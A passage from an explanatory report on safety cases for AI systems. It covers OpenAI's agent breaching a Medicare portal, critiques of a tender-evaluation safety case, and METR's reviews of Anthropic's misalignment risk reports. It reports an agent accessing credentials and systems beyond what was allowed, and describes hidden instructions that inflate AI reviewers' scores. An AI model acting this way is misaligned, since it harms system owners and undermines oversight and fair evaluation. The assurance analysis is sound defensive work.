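| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have learned of the breach |
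| 24 September | The government announces it |

The breach therefore went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for almost eight weeks, and was found only because a different incident prompted a search through billions of test and training runs. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Services Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

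The agent retrieved public and non-public statistics, read internal files and wrote at least one small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's first email also reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Playtech's *OpenAI explică oficial cum agentul său a spart un portal* summarises a later account, in which OpenAI said the agent had accessed credentials and source code but did not disclose whose credentials they were or what they gave access to.

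The account of the other sites also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the government announced the breach, the deputy prime minister said the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared to have been normal. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration details.

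A server that publishes statistics rarely needs to run commands or create files for a visitor, so an alarm on either might have alerted Services Australia's staff the same morning. Even without an alarm, a log of the files the agent opened would have let them check OpenAI's statement about credentials as soon as they read it, and replace any that were exposed. The log would have to be on another machine, because an intruder who can run commands on a server may be able to edit the logs stored there. These measures may have been hard to add to the old portal. The minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform.

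Records shorten the delay only if somebody examines them. OpenAI's strategy chief told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models live during tests. This allowed it to notify the New South Wales government of another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate also monitors government networks, and in 2025 it warned public bodies of possible malicious activity 223 times, according to Insurance Business' *Australia’s cyber posture shows progress*. Such monitoring did not catch the Medicare breach, and the prime minister asked investigators to find out why government systems had missed it.

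Until now, AI companies in Australia have decided for themselves whether to report such breaches. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines and creates no duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). A deadline that started when a company discovered a breach could have removed most of OpenAI's four-week delay, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI looked.

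A log of the government's own agents would not have recorded this outside agent. A control tower like the UAE's would not have detected it, because the agent had no reason to connect to it. The water company has the same gap, because somebody else's agent would try to reach the pumps without going through the enforcement layer. The company therefore also needs logs from the pump controllers and from the edge of its network.

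## A worked government case: AI in tender evaluation

Lee and colleagues wrote a short safety case for an AI system that scores tenders, which are bids for government contracts. They concluded that the system could be safely adopted. No instrument can show that a bid deserved 7 out of 10 rather than 5, whereas an auditor can count the pump agent's hazardous commands using pressure and water level readings. Their account is detailed enough for an outsider to check, and the argument has serious gaps.

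### The pilot and its claim

In the existing process, two people independently score each tender on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss the difference or bring in a third person. The pilot replaced one of the two reviewers with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The team gave the model the tender and the scoring rules each time, and deliberately did not train it on past tenders. Training on past scores would have taught the model to imitate earlier reviewers, so it would have agreed with people more often without necessarily judging any better.

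The top claim is that the process with AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the process with two people. Lee and colleagues needed a comparator because they had no correct scores to test against. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, set out the method behind the case, and four of the five also worked on the case itself. They give four reasons why right answers may be missing, all of which apply to tenders:

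- Unknowable: nobody finds out how a losing bidder would have performed.
- Delayed: fraud by a winning supplier may come to light only years later.
- Expensive: a panel of experts could spend hours on each bid, but not on thousands of them.
- Withheld: an organisation could measure how well its own reviewers perform, but may not want to.

The method estimates the change in risk, ΔR, by subtracting the old process's risk from the new one's. A negative result means the new process is less risky. Risk covers performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. Chen and colleagues allow an evaluator to call one process better only if it is no worse on any of the chosen measures and better on at least one. If each process is better on some measures, the evaluator must say that the two can't be ranked.

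### The argument and its evidence

The safety case has this structure:

- Top claim: the process with AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the process with two people.
  - Comparative argument: reviewers are no less consistent when one of them is an AI model.
    - Evidence: inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% between people, a difference of −0.2 percentage points.
  - Threshold argument: the remaining risk of inconsistent decisions is below a limit of 5%, set in advance.
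    - Evidence: a statistical analysis of the same trial, at 95% confidence.

Both arguments rest on 200 synthetic tenders, which the team prepared using past scoring rules. Human-human pairs and human-AI pairs scored all 200 under the same protocol. Lee and colleagues recommended monitoring agreement and fairness after adoption.

They considered a third, normative argument, which would have justified the choice of comparator by appeal to policy or accepted practice. They left it out as unnecessary because the government's procurement rules already accept evaluation by two people. But those rules show only that officials authorised the old process, not how often it picks the wrong supplier.

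The top claim, that the new process is at least as safe and fair as the old one, also goes well beyond the evidence. The team measured differences in fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but Lee and colleagues report figures only for inconsistency. By Chen and colleagues' own rule, one measure out of nine can't establish the claim.

### Agreement is not correctness

Evaluators can agree on a wrong score, as a recent British procurement shows. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted a video service built into its web pages, and three evaluators agreed to give one bid 7 on a technical question. Their agreement would have counted as perfect consistency, but one of them still doubted that the product met the requirement and raised the matter with a manager. The department reopened scoring on that question for every bidder, and this bid's score fell to 1, below the minimum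 of 4. The bidder sued over its exclusion and lost, according to Mondaq's *Transparency, Bias And Bid Re-moderation*.

Greater agreement between reviewers can make a process less safe, because a third person steps in only when they disagree. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each bid passes or fails, and each is wrong about 10% of bids. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of bids and agree on the wrong answer for 1%. If one of them is replaced by an AI model that is also wrong about 10% of bids but shares half of the remaining reviewer's errors, the pair disagrees on only 10% of bids but agrees on the wrong answer for 5%, so five times as many errors go uncaught.

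The tender trial did not measure how many errors GPT-4o shares with people, but other work gives reason to worry. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI models marked other models' answers to riddles and agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with one another, but two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors and were lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. An AI tender evaluator with the same weakness might be too generous to polished bids.

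Adding a second AI model as a check would probably not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

### Did the system meet its threshold?

Lee and colleagues do not define inconsistency, and whether the system passed depends on the definition. The calculations that follow are not from their paper. The 2.8% figure can't be a percentage of tenders, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. It might be an average gap between scores or a percentage of individual scores. If each tender received five scores, 28 inconsistent scores out of 1,000 would give exactly 2.8%.

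The 5% limit is ambiguous too. The formula in the threshold argument applies it to the difference between the two processes, but the conclusion compares it with the AI process's own rate of 2.8%. Suppose that reviewers were inconsistent on 6 of the 200 tenders in each process. The two readings then give opposite results:

| What the 5% limits | Observed | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Result | Highest inconsistency allowed |
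|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI process's own rate | 3% | 5.8% | Fails | 5% |
| The increase over the human process | 0 points | About 3 points | Passes | 8% |

If the figure were instead 28 of 1,000 independent scores, the upper bound on the rate would be about 3.8% and the system would pass on either reading. But scores for the same tender, like the pump agent's hourly commands, are unlikely to be independent, and ignoring this can change a result. When Hossain and colleagues treated every AI judge's vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared if they counted each test item only once.

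The system passes most easily if the 5% is a margin on the difference, but that is generous for a process that starts at 3%. Inconsistency could rise to 8%, more than two and a half times the original rate, which would mean 1,000 more inconsistent evaluations in a scheme with 20,000 applications. Lee and colleagues don't explain why 5% is acceptable, although they criticise other safety cases in their literature review for leaving acceptance criteria vague.

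The trial supports the narrower claim that, on 200 synthetic tenders, GPT-4o and a person were inconsistent with each other about as often as two people were.

### Synthetic tenders and real applications

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency planned to introduce AI-assisted evaluation in February 2026 for its Digital Marketplace, through which government bodies hire IT workers and consultants. Lee and colleagues don't name the agency behind their pilot, but the two projects may be connected. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the Digital Transformation Agency worked with Data61, the part of CSIRO where most of Lee's team is based.

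The agency tried its system on 268 past applications, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. Reviewers gave a case study of each supplier's earlier work a rating from 1 to 5, and the agency counts ratings within one point of each other as agreement. Two people agreed 81% of the time, and a person and the AI agreed 84%. The average gap was 0.92 points between two people and 0.76 between a person and the AI.

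Two people therefore disagreed on 19% of the real applications, over six times the 3.0% inconsistency in the synthetic trial. The two trials may define disagreement differently, but an assessor should ask whether the synthetic tenders were unusually easy to score. Real bids can be incomplete, contradictory or deliberately vague, and people who write test cases from a scoring rubric may leave such bids out.

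Agreement within one point is also an easy test to pass. A program that gave every supplier 3 out of 5 without reading anything would agree with every human rating from 2 to 4. The agency also measured correlation, meaning whether the two reviewers tend to give high ratings to the same suppliers. That measure would expose such a program.

The agency's rules bar the AI from rejecting an application or deciding whether a supplier offers value for money. Pollock reports that if the AI's score differs significantly from the person's, or the case study is rated unacceptable, the agency sets the AI's score aside and a second person reviews the application. These rules give good protection against an AI that is too harsh, but much less when the person and the AI both overrate a weak supplier, because their agreement counts in the supplier's favour.

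Synthetic tenders are also not written by real bidders who want to win. In a real tender, suppliers write the documents that the model reads, so they could hide instructions in them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes research in which hidden instructions in academic papers led AI reviewers to inflate their ratings. Lee and colleagues' general pattern for comparative safety cases includes exercises in which people or AI systems try to make the evaluator fail, but they report no such exercises for the tender system.

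A supplier's choice of AI writing tool could affect who wins a contract, even if no bidder is trying to cheat. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a study of 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which AI evaluators favoured applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. GPT-4o, the model used in the tender pilot, had the strongest bias. AI-assisted bids are already a noticeable factor in public procurement, according to techUK (2025).

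### Evidence that would repair the case

An agency could fill most of these gaps before relying on the system. It should start with real tenders from closed competitions, which people have already scored. The Digital Transformation Agency planned to use 6,448 applications in its next test. Senior evaluators could then score a few hundred bids carefully enough for the agency to trust the results.

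Chen and colleagues suggest reserving scarce expert checks for critical or high-risk cases when the person and the AI disagree. This saves effort but would miss errors that the person and the AI both make, so the panel should also check a random sample of bids on which they agree. If 2% of agreed scores were seriously wrong, a sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Real tenders lack known right answers, so staff could plant errors in test bids. They could take a sound bid and remove a required certificate, make the prices add up incorrectly, or describe a product that only appears to meet a requirement, as in the video procurement. They could then compare how often each kind of pair notices the errors. The agency should also test for manipulation by giving some copies of a bid extra text meant to sway the model and checking whether those copies score higher.

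The agency should break down the results by type of supplier, such as small and large firms, newcomers and existing contractors, and bids written with and without AI. The 200 tenders in the pilot would be far too few. If 20 came from small firms and reviewers were consistent on every one, the true rate of inconsistency for small firms could still be as high as 14%. The agency could also change only the supplier's name on a bid and compare the results. In the video procurement, the court faulted an evaluator for comparing one bid with a product already in use, which was not among the published criteria. A language model might likewise draw on what it learned in training about a well-known company.

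Finally, the agency has to choose a margin and justify it before the trial. It should explain how an inconsistent evaluation harms a supplier and the public. If the agency later changes the model, it should still compare the new version with the human process.

A stricter margin also needs a much larger trial. Suppose the two processes are equally consistent, with reviewers disagreeing on 3% of tenders. The agency would need about 3,600 tenders for each process to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the AI adds no more than one percentage point to that rate. With 200, the smallest margin it would have the same chance of meeting is about four points, so a 5% margin may have suited the size of the trial better than it protected the bidders' interests.

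## Reviewing the argument for gaps

Reading the tender safety case was enough to find its main faults, such as a claim of fairness supported only by figures for inconsistency. An assessor can find many faults this way before asking for any new tests.

### Five checks, in order

The order saves work. If the claim describes a different system from the one in service, the quality of its evidence no longer matters.

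| Check | Common fault | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The claim matches the real deployment | The authors describe the system as they designed or piloted it | Versions, connections or staffing on site differ from those in the document |
| Each step follows | All the sub-claims could be true and the claim above them false | A claim rests directly on a test result, or contains a word such as "fair" that no sub-claim mentions |
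| Each piece of evidence says what the authors claim | The summary is stronger than the result | The summary omits the sample size, or its figures differ from the original |
| Assumptions have owners | Nobody would notice if an assumption became false | "It is assumed that", with no name or date beside it |
| The authors looked for contrary evidence | They collected only support | Every test in the document passed |

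The assessor should start by visiting the pumping station. If the settings page there shows version 5 of the model but the safety case covers version 4, the assessor can send the document back the same day. To check a step in the argument, the assessor can set the evidence aside and ask whether the claim could be false even if every sub-claim were true. The small safety case at the start of this subject fails that test because its sub-claims leave out pressure surges.

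Reviewers need to open the original files to check the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an argument by Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the model's use. One response to a question was missing, and Anthropic counted it as a "no" in its summary. This error mattered because the sample was small, which METR also criticised.

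Each assumption needs an owner who would notice if it stopped being true. The enforcement layer assumes that night-time demand lowers the reservoir by 4 percentage points an hour, and a new housing estate or a closed factory would make that wrong. To check for contrary evidence, the assessor can ask for every failed test and the name of the person assigned to try to make the system fail. If nobody had that job, a lack of bad results is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

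### Listing the reasons a claim could be false

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University built a method called eliminative argumentation around defeaters. Its users list the reasons to doubt a claim, then remove each one with evidence or a change to the design. They record whatever they can't remove as residual doubt. Another hundred successful tests add nothing if they only address a doubt that earlier tests had already removed.

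The method has three kinds of defeater. Suppose the water company scans its network, finds no other connection to the pumps, and concludes that there is none. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a contractor having started a pump from a laptop last month. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the scan having used an old list of addresses. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the evidence. For example, even a perfect scan would miss a modem that was switched off, because scans find only devices that respond.

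The claim "no command reaches the pumps except through the enforcement layer" is false as worded, because the hard-wired trips can stop a pump, staff can use hand switches, and the fixed timetable takes over when the agent stops. The company needs the narrower claim that, while the agent is in control, no outside computer can command the pumps except through the enforcement layer.

There may already be evidence against the narrower claim, in the three pump starts that showed up on the station's electricity meter but not in the log. Suppose staff trace one of them to a hand switch, which the new wording allows, although the layer should still have counted it. They trace the other two to a contractor's maintenance laptop, so the narrower claim is false as well until the company closes that route. Its list of defeaters might then look like this:

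| Reason the claim could be false | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance laptop can start a pump | Fits a keyed switch that disconnects the agent before the laptop port works, then tries the laptop again | Removed |
| The pump maker's remote support link can send commands | Unplugs the link, and reconnects it only for repairs with the agent off | Removed |
| The agent's credential also works on the pump controllers | Logs in with the credential and fails to reach them | Removed |
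| The layer passes commands unchecked while it restarts | Restarts it 50 times with a bad command waiting, and none gets through | Residual doubt |
| An administrator alters the layer's software | Requires two people to approve any change | Residual doubt, owned by the head of cyber security |
| There is a connection that nobody listed | Traces every cable into the controllers, and compares the meter with the log each month | Residual doubt, owned by the station manager |

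The restart test leaves doubt because 50 successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the layer fails in fewer than about 6% of restarts. Changing the controllers to accept only commands carrying the layer's digital signature would give stronger assurance, because an unsigned command passed on by a restarting layer would then do no harm.

An entry marked "removed" can also have defeaters of its own. For example, a contractor might leave the key in the switch, or someone might fit a bypass during a repair. The assessor should examine these entries as closely as the open ones.

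The method's weak point is the last row of the table. Removing every listed doubt establishes the claim only if the list is complete, and nobody can prove that it is. The company can improve the list by asking people who did not design the system, such as the contractor with the laptop, to add to it.

### Separating the reasoning from the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, also uses defeaters, but it requires the assessor to judge the reasoning separately from the evidence. Every step above the evidence should be deductively valid, meaning that the claim must be true if its sub-claims are. Where a step is not valid, they add a side-claim that states what is missing.

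The water company might argue as follows:

1. While the agent is in control, no outside computer can command the pumps except through the enforcement layer.
2. The layer passes no command that breaks the written limits.
3. Therefore the agent cannot send the pumps a hazardous command.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a side-claim that every hazardous command breaks a written limit, and that claim may be false. Two pump starts an hour are within the limit but might crack an old main if they continue for years. Testing the layer for longer would never reveal this, so the company needs an engineer's assessment of the pipe.

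One way to measure the weight of a piece of evidence is to ask how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is that there is no other connection, and, using invented figures, that a network scan comes back clean 99% of the time when this is true and 60% of the time when it is false. A clean scan is then only 1.65 times as likely if the claim is true. If tracing every cable would miss a connection 5% of the time, a clean result from tracing is about 20 times as likely if the claim is true. Cable tracing is therefore much better evidence, even though the scan produces a longer report.

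METR's review of the Opus 4.6 argument found both a gap in the reasoning and weak evidence. Anthropic considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. The survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A bigger survey would help strengthen the evidence but would not fix the gap in the reasoning.

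Requiring valid steps moves much of the doubt into the side-claims rather than removing it. Somebody still has to decide whether the old main can withstand two starts an hour, but the question is now written down, so an assessor can put it to someone who knows about pipes.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official review, which appeared in 2009.

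BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took four years, and the review called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

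The review explained that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the passage). A long record without a disaster is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a fire that needs a leak and a hot surface in the same place, especially as seals age. A water company that has never had a flood could easily make the same mistake.

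Some of the faults were easy to see in the documents. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the review found that the company did not disclose this when it handed the work over. An assessor could have found the open hazards in a few minutes by counting the open entries in the hazard log. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry simply accepted that the company had done the job, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

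Haddon-Cave also recommended less use of PowerPoint. He later told the nuclear industry that slides lead an audience to watch rather than think (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Attending a presentation about a safety case is therefore not a substitute for reviewing it.

### Do safety cases invite wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook on STPA, thinks the problem with the Nimrod's safety case is inherent in safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Engineers already try to design safe systems, so a safety analyst who sets out to show that a system is safe will mostly repeat their thinking. The analyst adds something only by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

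Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar complaint. Feakins and colleagues report that he objects to the "epistemic effects" of safety cases and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

Defenders reply that this criticism describes badly done safety cases. Feakins and colleagues say that authors should gather evidence about risks throughout development and base the safety case on it, and that not doing so leads to "paper safety". Using defeaters also addresses part of Leveson's charge, because authors must then look for reasons to doubt the case. This reply is only partly convincing, because an author who wants approval can fill the list of defeaters with doubts that are easy to remove. Somebody with no stake in the result should therefore write at least some of the list. Leveson's alternative has a related weakness, because a company that commissions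 a hazard analysis may also want it to find nothing expensive to fix.

There is little evidence on whether reviews catch faults. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) and found enough logical fallacies to help build a classification. Careful readers can therefore find faults in finished documents, but the survey could not establish what share of faults they find or whether correcting them prevents accidents.

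An operator can roughly estimate how many faults a review has missed by hiring two assessors who don't confer. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second assessor found half of the first one's 12. If the second assessor also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The two found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both assessors will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones. The company can also plant a few faults in a copy of the safety case and see how many an assessor reports.

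### The critique of frontier AI safety cases

In their March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers who write safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) use the name but omit much of the method. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing out that nuclear plants and aircraft have them. Feakins and colleagues reply that if none of the techniques from those industries carry over, the success of safety cases there is no reason to use them for AI.

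Feakins and colleagues argue that the field starts too late, at the point of release, and that it defines hazards poorly. Some influential work counts only catastrophes as hazards, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions, and who decides. Traditional practice is to record the wrong goal as a hazard at once and then estimate how likely and how severe the harm might be.

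They also object to splitting the argument into pieces, such as a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They criticise a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, since they expect a more capable and opaque model to need a safer organisation around it. The Nimrod safety case supports their view, because three competent organisations produced it and it still missed a fuel leak beside a hot pipe.

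Their alternative is a sample argument that covers two dangers. A model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it might only pretend to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. To limit weapons knowledge, for instance, a developer might start with the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add more training to catch what still gets through, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

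The sample, which Feakins and colleagues offer as an illustration, would have a gap if read as a finished case. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but a model could be safe in both respects the sample covers and still cause a catastrophe in a third way. Feakins and colleagues also accept that AI researchers' tests are rigorous and that the researchers are not trying to produce documents that merely confirm what they believe.

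For an operator, the most useful part of the critique is the demand for a record of decisions. A water company can show when it chose the limits on the reservoir, which alternatives it rejected, and who accepted the remaining risk, even though it can't reconstruct how its supplier trained the model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes a section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, that resembles a safety case. It sets out eight claims. Some concern the models' abilities, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the models' tendencies, or the safeguards that would limit the harm if a model misbehaved. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

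In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess. They based this mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

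A safety case can rely on a model's limited capability even when its other arguments are weak. A model that can't carry out a long covert plan will fail at one even if its aims are harmful and the monitoring is poor. By contrast, an argument from alignment has to rule out aims that the model might conceal, and an argument from safeguards has to show that they catch misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

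METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could not have found this out by applying all five checks to the published report, because it left those examples out. An operator that relies on a supplier's published safety documents is in the same position.

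Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter, which led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk. During those months, anyone whose argument depended on the filter was relying on an incomplete safeguard.

An argument from limited capability gets weaker with each new model. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already judged the risk low partly because of limited capability. By November 2026, METR was less comfortable with another part of the August report, on AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning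 threshold.

METR has more than once agreed with a conclusion but criticised the support for it. On Opus 4.6, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests. An assessor should judge separately whether a safety case's conclusion is right and whether the document supports it. If the pump agent is probably safe but the document doesn't show why, the assessor should return the document, because the company will rely on it when something changes.

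### What makes an assessor independent

QinetiQ was a separate organisation from BAE Systems and had the title of independent adviser, but this did no good because QinetiQ hadn't read the reports. An assessor's independence also depends on who pays it, what it may see, and who can stop publication.

METR is more financially independent than most assessors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. That access still gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

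In METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic, greater access to internal evidence came with more redaction. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, whose accuracy they had limited means of checking. For a November assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

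A regulator with legal powers can avoid part of this trade-off. Nuclear inspectors can read confidential documents and refuse permission based on what they read, so the public doesn't have to judge the evidence. METR had no such power over Anthropic's models.

The water company has to choose its own assessor, and the contract should set a fee that is the same whatever the verdict. The assessor should be able to see failed tests and talk to staff without a manager present, and should report to the board rather than to the team that built the system. The company should pay for enough days for the assessor to read everything.

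### Language models as drafters and reviewers

Language models can already write something that looks like a safety case. In *Prompting GPT-4 to Support Automatic Safety Case Generation* (2024), Mithila Sivakumar, Alvine Boaye Belle and colleagues compared safety cases generated by GPT-4 with existing ones, and found the model's arguments moderately accurate and close in meaning to the originals. Today's models would probably do better, but resemblance to an existing safety case is a poor test of whether an argument is sound. The Nimrod's safety case also looked like a proper one, despite its serious flaws. A model with no information about the pumping station can write a fluent paragraph about its maintenance laptop even if the station doesn't have one.

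Using AI to draft a safety case also shifts work to the assessor. A company could generate 300 pages in an afternoon, and someone would then have to check every statement against the plant. An assessor can reasonably ask the company to name a person who has checked each item of evidence and can answer questions about it.

Language models are better suited to looking for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024), by Usman Gohar, Michael Hunter and colleagues, tested this on the safety arguments for two systems. The models found defeaters that analysts already knew about and suggested feasible new ones. A good suggestion might reveal a route to the pumps that nobody had listed, and an engineer loses only a few minutes on a bad one. Two systems are too few to show how many defeaters a model would miss, so a short list from a model isn't evidence that few exist.

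Approval by an AI model deserves much less weight. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. Claude may well spot errors, but it is a poor independent assessor of an argument about whether Claude models can be trusted. A model from another company would be somewhat more independent, though it may share many of the same blind spots. An author could also hide instructions in the document to sway an AI reviewer, as researchers have done in academic papers.

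Operators can test an AI reviewer on their own documents before using it. The water company could delete pressure surges from its list of hazards, swap the scan results for those of another station, and remove the owner's name from an assumption. It could then give the altered copy to the model and to an experienced engineer and compare what each finds.

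## Judging how much confidence the argument earns

A review rarely removes every doubt. At the pumping station, the water company still can't rule out that the enforcement layer passes commands unchecked while it restarts, or that the pumps have a connection nobody has listed. Somebody has to decide whether the argument is strong enough to act on despite these doubts.

### Risk and doubt

The company claims that fewer than one in 10,000 commands could cause harm. This is a claim about risk, which is how often the system would fail if the safety case is right. Doubt is the chance that the safety case is wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. The forecaster's predictions of sun have been right 19 times in 20, which measures how reliable the forecaster is.

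Doubt can matter far more than risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give a cautious way to combine the two. Call the doubt x and the claimed probability of failure y. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and a command fails with probability y at most. With probability x the claim is false, and the cautious assumption is that every command then fails. The overall probability of failure is therefore no more than:

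x + (1 − x)y = x + y − xy

With 5% doubt and a claimed rate of one in 10,000, the bound is 0.0501, or about one in 20. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, so if further testing brought the claimed rate down to one in a million but left the doubt at 5%, the bound would still be about one in 20. To support a bound of one failure in 1,000, the company would have to get its doubt below about 0.09%, or be more than 99.9% sure of the whole argument.

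The bound is so high because it assumes the system will certainly fail if the argument is wrong. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a milder version that replaces this assumption with an estimate of the risk in that case. Suppose the agent without its enforcement layer proposes one hazardous command in 1,000, and the company can show that the rate would be no higher than this if its argument were wrong. With 5% doubt, the overall rate is then 1.45 in 10,000, which still exceeds the company's limit. If the argument supported a stricter claim of one in 100,000, the overall rate would be about 0.6 in 10,000 and the system would pass, although doubt would still contribute more than four-fifths of the total. The fallback estimate needs separate evidence, such as trials of the agent without the layer, because it must hold even if the main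 argument is wrong.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a claim depends on ten sub-claims and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they may not be independent, the assessor can add the ten 5% doubts to get an upper limit of 50% on the chance that at least one sub-claim is false. Joint confidence is therefore at least 50% however the sub-claims depend on one another, and it could be as high as 95% if they would all fail together.

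Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations but no longer do for general use. The results are always very low for a large argument and depend little on its structure. A careful author who splits one vague step into five precise ones may get a lower result than a careless author who does not.

In their newer method, the calculation depends on why an argument has several sub-claims. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, the assessor multiplies the doubts. For example, if testing leaves 5% doubt and automatic code analysis leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%. The assessor then multiplies the resulting 99.5% confidence by the confidence that the two lines are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, the final confidence is just under 90%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the formula assigns zero confidence to the case where the lines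 turn out to be related.

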